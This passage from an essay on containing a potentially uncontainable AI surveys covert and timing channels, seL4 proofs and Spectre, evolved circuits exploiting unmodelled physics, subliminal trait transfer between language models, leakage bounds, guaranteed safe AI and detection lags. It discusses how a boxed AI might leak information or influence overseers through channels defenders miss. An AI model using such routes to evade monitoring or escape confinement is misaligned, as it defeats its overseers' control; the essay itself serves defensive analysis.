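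- **Storage channels** use anything the system stores that the confined program can alter and an outside program can read. This includes unlikely things, such as whether a file is currently open.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program needs for its work, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how much the program slows down others on the same machine.

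Researchers now usually call storage channels covert channels too. Some reserve "side channel" for leaks from programs that aren't trying to send anything, but the term's wider sense includes deliberate signals.

Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical because even reading data involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer fix the program's effect on each channel in advance. The hospital would agree on the bill beforehand, and the operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its load matched the agreed pattern. The hospital would have to know that the channel exists, but it wouldn't have to understand the code, because the method works whatever message the program is trying to send. Lampson thought there were many channels, but a finite number, and he did not expect anyone to find a rigorous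 way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

Looking for faults is not enough either. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is probably the strongest test of the defender's position. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code always follows its specification, assuming the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind the work, added a theorem about information flow through the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Later proofs covered the binary code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project claims that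 seL4 has the highest assurance of any operating system kernel.

The information-flow theorem concerns a program, High, that holds a secret, and another, Low, that must not learn it. Let O(s) be everything Low can observe when the secret is s. No information flows from High to Low if O(s) = O(s′) for every pair of secrets s and s′. The theorem covers any program High might run, including ones nobody has written yet, so the defender gets the universal guarantee he wants without having to list attacks.

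However, O includes only what is in the mathematical model. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the seL4 verification does not model time. If High's secret makes Low's work take twelve milliseconds instead of ten, but Low's outputs are otherwise the same, the two runs count as identical.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model captures every relevant information channel. The project states that this assumption is false, so the conclusion holds "only for the channels visible in the model". A short list of assumptions still helps a reviewer, who can concentrate on them instead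 of reading many thousands of lines of code.

A specification can also permit a leak by being too loose. If it requires only that a function return some integer, a function that returns a secret number satisfies it. The seL4 team avoided this by specifying exactly what every observable result must be, but this works only for results the specification describes.

### Timing channels and Spectre

A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. The instruction set, the agreed description of what the hardware does for software, mostly leaves caches out because they affect only speed. But one program's activity changes what remains in a shared cache, and so changes how fast the next program runs. The designers were right that speed didn't affect correctness, but differences in speed can reveal one program's secrets to another.

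Spectre, a class of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, let attackers learn secrets across the boundaries between programs. Modern processors guess what a program will do next, start the work early, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work left traces in the caches that attackers could use, though designers had treated it as if it had never happened. In Lampson's case, the sender was a program written to leak. Buckley, Sison and colleagues point out in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) that the Spectre attacks built the sender out of pieces of innocent code, so a defender could have checked every program for malice and still lost the secret.

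The seL4 proofs were still valid for the machine as modelled, but the real machine had effects that the model left out.

*Time Protection* (Ge et al., 2018) argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks by separating programs in time, as they already do in memory, and tested the idea in seL4. When the processor switches programs, the system clears the state that the first program left in the processor core. It also divides the larger caches between programs, and always waits for the longest time that clearing could take, so that the delay reveals nothing. This worked well but not completely on ordinary x86 and Arm processors, because they had no instruction to clear some of their internal state. Other researchers later added such an instruction to an open-source processor, which increased the chip's area by 0.4% and removed every timing channel they knew of on that chip.

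Proving that no such channel remains is harder, because manufacturers deliberately leave the exact order of memory accesses unspecified. Buckley and colleagues got round this by taking the set of all addresses a program might access and reasoning about every possible sequence of accesses within it. If two programs' sets stay in separate parts of the cache, the order doesn't matter. The proof is a good example of the reply because it doesn't depend on the details that manufacturers leave unspecified.

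Their result applies only to programs running in complete isolation from one another on one processor core, with hardware that satisfies a stated contract. In October 2023 the team was still repairing seL4's existing proofs, which run to well over a million lines, and had yet to connect them to the new model of timing. The work did not cover heat, power consumption, sound or radio emissions. Still, it was considerable progress, because seL4's developers had originally considered a proof about timing channels infeasible.

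### The oscillator that picked up a radio signal

The idea that a computer's transistors might act as a radio has a precedent in an experiment unrelated to security. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal. The algorithm built each candidate from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, measured its output, and varied the candidates that scored best. The goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

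A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when he examined them with an oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

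Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and earlier ones had needed the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell also simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance he expected, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

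The algorithm found the route because it tested real hardware and kept whatever worked. It was set up only to raise a score and had no information about radios. The route relied on known physics. Engineers had understood radio for a century but had not treated the circuit board as an aerial.

The experiment also gives the reply some support. The radios passed the automatic measurement, but a second measurement with the oscilloscope exposed them before anyone had explained how they worked. The search also needed repeated trials on physical circuits. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a new kind of sensor in this way, because it contains only the influences that the experimenter put into it. An AI without feedback from its own hardware would find it harder to discover such a route by trial and error, although it might work one out if it understood the hardware.

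### A preference passed on through numbers

In these examples, something physical lies outside the model. Content can also carry information that an inspector misses even after reading all of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

The main experiment by Cloud's team started with two copies of one model. They told the first copy, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this removed 23% to 38% of the answers, and Cloud's team kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained the second copy, the student, on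 those numbers alone. When they then asked the student about its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

Cloud and his colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or closely match in behaviour. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises their theorem for the shared-base case as showing that one small enough training step on any output from the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

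A simplified calculation shows why. Let θ be the weights of the shared base model and θ + δ those of the teacher, with δ small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix describing how outputs respond to changes in the weights. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the first step moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and δ is δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|², which is never negative. A student with a different base has a different J, so the overlap could be negative. The calculation covers only the weights, so whether the student then names owls has to be tested by experiment.

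Follow-up work in 2026 has confirmed the effect and complicated the conditions:

- **A shared base model.** Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models that started from different random weights and saw their training data in a different order. But it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.
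- **The training method.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that the effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared when they trained a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, and then mostly when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) as the training. In one case a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with an empty one.
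- **The size of the adapter.** Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that the effect is an artifact. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time and a student with the smallest possible adapter 87% of the time. Full training needed far more data to pick up the preference.
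- **Images.** Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student trained on numbers as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. That shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift. The same direction would mean something else in another model.

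So the filter correctly finds no mention of owls, because the data contains none. But a statistical pattern still passes through, and it affects only a model built like the teacher.

### Checks that can find the hidden trait

A better check can sometimes find the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that would have made the base model most likely to write the numbers. Their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One existing method did so in 7, and seven others never did. A defender could run this check before training anything on the data, without knowing which trait to look for, but would need a copy of the base model. The method was less reliable when researchers had implanted the trait by directly altering the teacher's internal activity.

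Egan and colleagues look at the changes in the student's weights instead. They train the base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a direction of change that every dataset produces to about the same degree. For each direction, they divide the variance of the change across datasets by the square of its mean. A hidden trait should give a low value, while ordinary skills should give a higher one because the tasks use them unequally. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to amplify it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait too erratic for the method to find is also less dangerous, because students won't reliably inherit it. This is reasonable for traits passed on by accident, but an attacker who needs only one student to inherit the trait can accept an erratic one.

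Testing a student's behaviour can miss a trait it has inherited. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference down a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait on every test question. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose the first teachers in two of the three chains for having many answers that passed the filter.

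### What a limit in bits per second guarantees

Defenders who can't close a covert channel can try to limit its capacity, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding alternative to blocking it. He also warned that a program can send data reliably through any nonzero effect on the system's performance, however small.

Suppose a receiver reads each binary signal correctly 51% of the time. The channel's capacity is then 1 − H(0.51), or about 0.00029 bits per signal, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At ten signals a second, a sender using a suitable code could transmit about 250 bits in a day, roughly the length of an encryption key.

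A limit of C bits per second means that no code can reliably carry more than about CT bits in T seconds. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to get out, so the limit protects a large database or the weights of a big AI model very well, but a 256-bit key would take only a little over four minutes.

A limit on total leakage can protect even a cryptographic key. If at most 20 bits ever leak, an attacker's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2²³⁶, which is still negligible.

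A similar limit applies to influence. An AI that can send B bits chooses among 2ᴮ messages. If a message picked at random would lead to harm with probability q, the AI's choice can lead to harm with probability at most 2ᴮq. One bit can therefore at most double the risk, but with 30 bits the factor exceeds a billion. The one-bit limit is reassuring for the boxed theorem prover if either answer would be almost harmless. But for Bob's worry about a choice between two policies, q is one half if one of them is disastrous, so the bound is 1.

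These guarantees depend on the defender having measured the right channel. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop information leaking through the power supply, and a receiver with better instruments can get more information from the same signal. The limit also has to apply to the combined output of every copy of the system, since a thousand machines at one bit per second can send a thousand bits per second.

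Subliminal learning shows how hard it is to narrow a channel that has a legitimate use. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can hold up to about a million bits, while specifying a favorite animal out of a thousand takes only about ten bits. A limit tight enough to block the preference would block nearly all the data. In one experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students had to match the teacher's internal state only on some randomly chosen dimensions. The transfer largely disappeared only when a single dimension was left. Feng and colleagues expected that keeping the student closer to its original weights would suppress the hidden preference, but it made the transfer stronger.

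Shielding avoids the need to count bits. A metal enclosure that keeps out radio waves would have kept the PCs' signals away from Layzell's circuits. Enclosures, separate power supplies and fixed response times each remove a class of routes. A defender who combines them can expect to leave far fewer routes open, but he still has to know which routes to block.

### Measuring at the harm

A defender who can't watch every route can still take measurements where the harm would happen, as the hospital does with its nightly comparison. The comparison would expose altered blood groups even if the intruder had learned the password from variations in a processor's speed. This is the best answer to side channels, and it works whenever the harm changes something the defender can measure, as stealing money or destroying equipment does.

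Comparing two copies of a hospital's records doesn't detect the harm when somebody has learned what they contain. An intruder who copies the records changes no blood groups, so the two copies still match. The effects of what he does with the information may eventually be measurable, but perhaps not by the hospital. Likewise, an outsider who obtains a weapon design or an AI model's weights can use them where the original owner has no instruments.

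## Unknown physical regularities

A defender who lacks a relevant fact about how the world works may measure in the right place but choose a quantity that the harm doesn't affect. Or he may trust a calculation that leaves out a real effect, and prepare for something much milder than what happens.

The missing fact could be a fundamental law, such as an undiscovered force. It could also be a regularity in familiar matter, such as how an alloy cracks, how a cell responds to a molecule, or how neighbouring parts of a chip disturb each other. Physicists have good reasons to think no undiscovered force matters at everyday energies, but nobody has similar reasons to rule out important undiscovered regularities in alloys, cells and chips.

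### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT (some accounts give 5). The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test.

The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, an isotope with one more neutron. A neutron that hits lithium-6 can split it into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. The designers relied on this reaction and assumed that the lithium-7 would do nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, which can cause further reactions. Fusion produced plenty of fast neutrons, so the bomb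 made much more tritium than the designers had calculated. The extra fusion also released more neutrons into the bomb's uranium, which added to the explosion.

Someone who checked every line of the designers' arithmetic would still have got about 6 megatons, because the mistake was in the list of reactions. Physicists could have exposed it by firing neutrons at lithium-7 and looking for tritium, since small accelerators could already produce neutrons of the right energy. The experiment wouldn't have required a bomb or a theory of why the nucleus splits, but they would have needed a reason to doubt this assumption among the many that went into the design.

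Planners could also have set a cautious upper limit. The energy a nuclear fuel can release depends on the masses of the nuclei before and after, whatever reactions occur. Only about a quarter of Bravo's fusion fuel burned, so planners who allowed for all of it burning would have prepared for far more than the actual 15 megatons. They would also have had to clear a much larger area for every test.

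Measuring the effect gave the right answer immediately, but too late to protect the people exposed. Fallout, much of it powdered coral, landed on the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls, whom the authorities evacuated three days later. It also contaminated 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died within the year.

### A circuit with cells that seemed to do nothing

The same kind of gap appears in a laboratory circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in 1996 in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Like the evolved radio, the circuit came from an evolutionary algorithm that tested its candidates on real hardware, in this case a chip made of small programmable cells. Each cell performs a simple logical operation and can pass the result to its neighbours. Thompson let the algorithm use 100 cells.

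The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a tone of 1,000 cycles a second and another for 10,000. It had no clock or outside components for timing the tones, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time them by itself. Many people thought the task impossible. The algorithm began with 50 random configurations and bred new ones from those that scored best. The run took two to three weeks, and by about the 4,100th generation the best circuit made no errors that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

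Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the connections showed that about half had no connected path to the output. He also held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that mattered, including some that the tracing had ruled out. One computed a value that no other cell received, yet holding that value constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

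An inspector with a complete and accurate wiring diagram would have concluded that these cells were unnecessary. The diagram describes an ideal digital chip, in which cells interact only through their connections. A real chip behaves that way only if its designers make sure that no other interactions affect it. Testing the cells showed that they mattered but not why, which supports the reply.

The automatic test missed some cells in one corner of the chip because each had so little influence, but holding them all constant together did noticeable damage. The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved and made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. A defender who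 tests a component in his laboratory therefore learns how it behaves there, but an AI that understood the chip better than the defender could design a part that behaves differently in a warm server room.

A defender who controls what gets built can refuse designs of this kind. Engineers normally divide a circuit into modules and restrict how the modules interact. Thompson points out that they would otherwise have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. An inspector can require the same restrictions.

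### Lead, gold and the missing aliens

Some domains leave less room for surprise. In Yudkowsky's example of lead and gold, atomic structure sets the limit. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus, which takes a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while changes to the nucleus usually involve millions. Non-radioactive reagents therefore can't turn one metal into the other, and we can be confident of this without considering every mixture.

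A defender wants this kind of argument, but it covers only chemical strategies. Physicists have turned minute quantities of lead into gold in particle accelerators.

Conservation of energy sets limits that don't depend on the method. A computer that draws one kilowatt for a day receives about 86 million joules, roughly the energy of 20 kilograms of TNT, and no program can get more than that out of the electricity. But a program could set off energy already stored nearby, as a detonator does, and it would need almost no energy to send a message that starts a war.

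The Fermi paradox is some evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before. If such travel were possible, a civilisation that arose almost anywhere could have reached us, and we see no sign of one. The strength of this evidence depends on how many civilisations there are. If we are alone, we would see no visitors whether or not such travel is possible. The argument also applies only to abilities that would be visible across space, so it does not count against an unfamiliar way of getting information out of a locked laboratory.

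### Carroll's case that everyday physics is complete

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) gives the most detailed argument for a limit in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. He argues that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, at the level of particles and forces. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for gravitational fields that aren't extremely strong.

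The argument relies on effective field theory. A physicist chooses a cutoff energy, Λ, and writes a theory for processes whose energy, E, is well below it. Unknown physics above Λ can affect those processes only through extra terms that shrink as E/Λ shrinks. Accelerators have tested collisions between individual particles up to about 10¹¹ eV. Chemical reactions involve about 10 eV at most, so E/Λ is around 10⁻¹⁰, and a term that shrinks with its square would change the result by about one part in 10²⁰. Carroll sets a generous limit for everyday life of 10⁹ eV per particle, which includes nuclear reactions.

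That still leaves undiscovered particles and forces that might act at low energies. Carroll's answer uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory which implies that if a particle can interact with electrons, then collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create it. Experiments at CERN measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and physicists know of three. This rules out another light particle that interacts with ordinary matter even as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with the body. Any new long-range force would also have to be extremely weak, because experiments limit it to less than a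 thousandth of the strength of gravity at distances of a millimetre or more.

People have thought before that they knew the basic laws. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, objects that leading minds could have made Carroll's claim at many times in history, such as in ancient Greece or after Newton. Carroll admits in an earlier blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, that scientists are infamous for such announcements. He answers that Newton's theory of gravity gave no indication of where it would fail. It might have failed for strong fields, weak fields, high speeds or antimatter, and only experiments could tell. By contrast, an effective field theory specifies the range of energies in which it should hold. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's question of why ours should be the first generation to know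 the real laws, at least for this level of description.

It does assume that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold at these energies, and Carroll lists ways in which the claim could be wrong. One is that a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles would not. He knows of no careful investigation of this possibility and sees little motivation for one. It is relevant to a defender because a computer is also an unusual arrangement of particles, but nothing suggests that such a force exists. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives significant credence to new laws connected with consciousness, but accepts that their effects would have to be very subtle because living creatures show no dramatic departures from known physics.

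### Known ingredients, unknown recipes

If Carroll is right, an AI would have to work with particles and forces we already know about, but we still wouldn't know everything it could do with them.

Castle Bravo shows the difference between knowing the fundamental laws and knowing their consequences. The neutrons that split its lithium-7 had energies of around 14 million eV, well inside the range that Carroll counts as everyday. The Core Theory, completed two decades later, covers the reaction, but physicists still rely heavily on measurement for the rates of such reactions. Thompson's chip is another example, and it involved nothing more exotic than electricity.

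Working out the consequences of physical laws is often impossible in practice. An exact quantum description of just 300 particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Approximations often work well, but physicists have to know which effects they can ignore. In 1986 two researchers in Switzerland found that certain ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than anyone expected. Decades later physicists still disagreed about why, although nobody thought a new force was responsible.

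Carroll calls it "ludicrous" to suppose we have the right theory of higher levels such as psychology. He also thinks the 1947 discovery of a particle called the pion was arguably the last advance in fundamental physics that anyone has used in technology. Since then, inventors have found increasingly sophisticated ways to manipulate known particles and forces. If they could produce microchips and gene editing that way, a much smarter agent could presumably go further without discovering a new law. The air conditioner would surprise its 10th-century observer just as much if he had the equations of the Core Theory but no way to solve them.

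The limit applies mostly to ingredients, but it still rules out some strategies completely. A sealed computer can't send a useful signal by an undiscovered force, because any such force would be too weak for a receiver to pick up. A defender who builds a shield therefore only has to defend against light, radio, heat, sound, electric current and the few other known carriers. He may still miss a route, as Layzell did with the radio signals from nearby PCs.

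### Guaranteed safe AI

If people know the ingredients but can't foresee the recipes, they might make the AI prove that its plan is safe before they carry it out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for doing this. All of them have three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
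- **A specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, to show that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or poisons. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The AI must then show that the risk of harm from each sequence stays below a set limit.

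The proof's value depends on the world model. Let W be the set of futures that the model allows and R the set of futures that can really happen. The verifier shows that every future in W meets the specification, which guarantees that the real system is safe only if W contains all of R. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the model cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, allow too many futures rather than too few. A proof about Castle Bravo based on the designers' list of reactions could have been flawless and still missed the 15-megaton explosion, which was in R but not in W. The seL4 proofs had a similar gap because their model left out time.

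The most ambitious version would derive its world models from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll as a reason to trust those laws, but they expect the computations to be immensely difficult. They also concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

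They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

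The last answer is right, and the advantage is real, because critics can challenge assumptions that are written down. The other two don't help much against a strongly uncontainable agent. Nobody at Bikini could have estimated ε reliably, because they didn't know that a reaction was missing. And the second answer shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI. The defenders would have to get it from the AI, which they don't trust, and check it with the knowledge they already have.

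Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals involving biology require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that researchers don't know what about 40% of our RNA does, or what the self-assembling RNA they recently found in the gut does. Others object that even with complete laws for chemistry and biology, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

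One of the co-authors answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a commenter called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce a useful model that safely overestimates what might happen. It is hard to make such a model useful when we know little about the system. For Bravo, a model that assumed all the fuel could burn would have been cautious and still informative. For an unfamiliar molecule in a human body, a model that allows everything we can't rule out would allow nearly anything, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. Someone also asked in the comments how anybody could build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, which works only if the set excludes enough behaviours for some plans to pass.

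Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system as it runs. If events contradict the world model, the operators would disable the AI, or hand over to a simpler backup where switching off is itself dangerous, as in a moving car. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and monitoring tests that model. The commenter who found the models ridiculous was therefore too harsh in thinking monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, monitoring is an effect check, so the operators must again decide what to measure.

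By 2026 the verifier had advanced the most, as that year's machine-checked mathematics showed, while the world model lagged behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, published in February 2026, still presents verifiable world models as a vision. It proposes an agent that learns to predict its environment while building a simplified, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites evidence that the parts are feasible, including methods that measure how far such a simplified version departs from the environment. Those measurements could reveal a neglected effect if it occurred while the agent was learning, but Bravo's designers had no earlier explosion of this kind to learn from.

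### When ignorance of the cause does no harm

An effect check works even when the cause is unknown if the quantity it measures is the harm itself, or is so closely tied to the harm that no unknown fact could let one occur without the other. The cold room is an example, because the householder feels the cold directly.

Instruments weaken this connection, because each one relies on some regularity. A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury, and we infer the temperature from how mercury expands. An opponent who could lengthen the column without warming the room could falsify the reading. The defender can add an instrument that works differently, such as one that measures the electrical resistance of a wire. The opponent would then have to shift both readings by matching amounts, and the defender can notice a mismatch without knowing its cause.

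The islanders on Rongelap could see white powder falling from the sky, but they couldn't see, smell or feel the radioactivity that made it harmful. Better thermometers would not have helped them. A Geiger counter would have detected the radioactivity at once, but only if someone had one and a reason to switch it on. A defender facing an agent that knows more physics, chemistry or biology than he does may be in the same position, able to see something harmful but without an instrument for the property that makes it so.

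He can detect more kinds of attack by counting the outcomes he ultimately cares about, such as illnesses and deaths. Almost any attack on human health must eventually change those numbers, whatever its mechanism, but they change only after people have been hurt.

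## Effects that appear too late

A measurement of the harm itself protects nobody if it changes only once the harm is permanent. Premise 4 of the reply is therefore about time, and it amounts to an inequality:

s + d + r < h

Here s is the time from the attacker's act until a measurable signal appears, d is the further time until the defender notices the signal, and r is the time he then needs to respond. The sum s + d is the detection lag. The harm becomes irreversible at time h.

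Suppose an intruder changes a patient's blood group in the hospital's records at 9 a.m., and the patient is due to receive blood at 3 p.m. The two copies of the records differ immediately, so s is zero. But the staff don't compare them until midnight, so d is fifteen hours, while h is six. If they compared the copies every hour, they would have at least five hours to correct the record.

### An outbreak that doubles every three days

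When harm grows exponentially, a short delay can use up most of the available time. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million catch a new virus, the total infected doubles every three days, and the city can no longer control the outbreak once the total reaches 100,000. That takes about ten doublings, so h is 30 days. Suppose also that sewage monitoring can detect the virus once 2,000 people have caught it, which takes 13 days, and that the laboratory needs another seven days to report, as CASPER did at its fastest. The city then has 10 days to respond.

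| Doubling time | Signal appears | Laboratory reports | Harm irreversible | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | day 9 | day 16 | day 20 | 4 days |
| 3 days | day 13 | day 20 | day 30 | 10 days |
| 6 days | day 26 | day 33 | day 60 | 27 days |

If the virus spreads half as fast, the time left to respond nearly triples, because the laboratory still takes only seven days. At a doubling time of three days, a test that could detect the virus at 1,000 infections instead of 2,000 would give the city three more days to respond, while cutting the laboratory's time from seven days to three would give it four more. The interval between samples also matters, because infections would grow fivefold in a week.

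Ten days is not long enough to develop a vaccine. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, notes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that the United States and the G7 planned to have one within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 11 November 2021, and 100 days later it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as much as half of Europe's population. Esvelt therefore puts more weight on defences people can prepare in advance, such as protective equipment for essential workers.

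### The same outbreak with sixty silent days

Suppose that nobody falls ill until 60 days after infection, and that the city relies on doctors to notice the outbreak. If infections double every three days, the harm becomes irreversible on day 30, before anyone has symptoms. Even if they double every six days, the total reaches 100,000 on about the day the first patients fall ill. If the city needs seven days to recognise the disease and ten more to respond, it will succeed only if infections take about eight days or more to double.

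Slow spread is not enough to save the city if the silent period is also long. If a virus stayed silent for ten years, infections that doubled only once a year would also multiply about a thousandfold before the first patients fell ill. Esvelt warns of stealthy agents resembling HIV, which might infect most of humanity before anyone saw their effects. A 2023 follow-up paper, *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, distinguishes "Wildfire" pandemics from "Stealth" ones. In a Wildfire pandemic, people can see the danger, and their justified fear of infection stops essential services. The main difficulty is responding fast enough. In a Stealth pandemic, the virus spreads quickly but has a long incubation period, so the first warning may come too late.

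Continuous sampling can shorten s because sequencing detects genetic material whether or not anyone is ill. If people start shedding the virus soon after they catch it, the signal appears on day 13 despite the silent period, and the city again has ten days. Esvelt recommends daily sequencing of sewage at major airports, including sewage from arriving flights. Comparing several airports helps because a sequence that appears at more than one may stand out before it has increased much at any of them. He estimated that covering all 328 ports of entry to the United States would cost less than a billion dollars a year.

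Esvelt was too confident in thinking that neither a natural pandemic nor an adversary could evade such a system, given how many growing sequences the Nucleic Acid Observatory later had to sort through. The response might also be slower than in a Wildfire pandemic, because officials would have to impose burdensome measures against a virus that had not yet made anyone ill. Esvelt accepts that much of the population may not recognise a subtle agent as a serious threat. This is one reason he also favours defences that work without anyone's cooperation, such as cleaner air.

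### The refrigerant and the ozone layer

Defenders can take decades to detect a harm and still survive it if the harm is slow and they can reverse it. Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a refrigerant in 1928, and manufacturers began selling them in the early 1930s. CFCs replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants, so householders had good reason to think them an improvement.

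In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and later amendments turned its limits into an almost complete ban.

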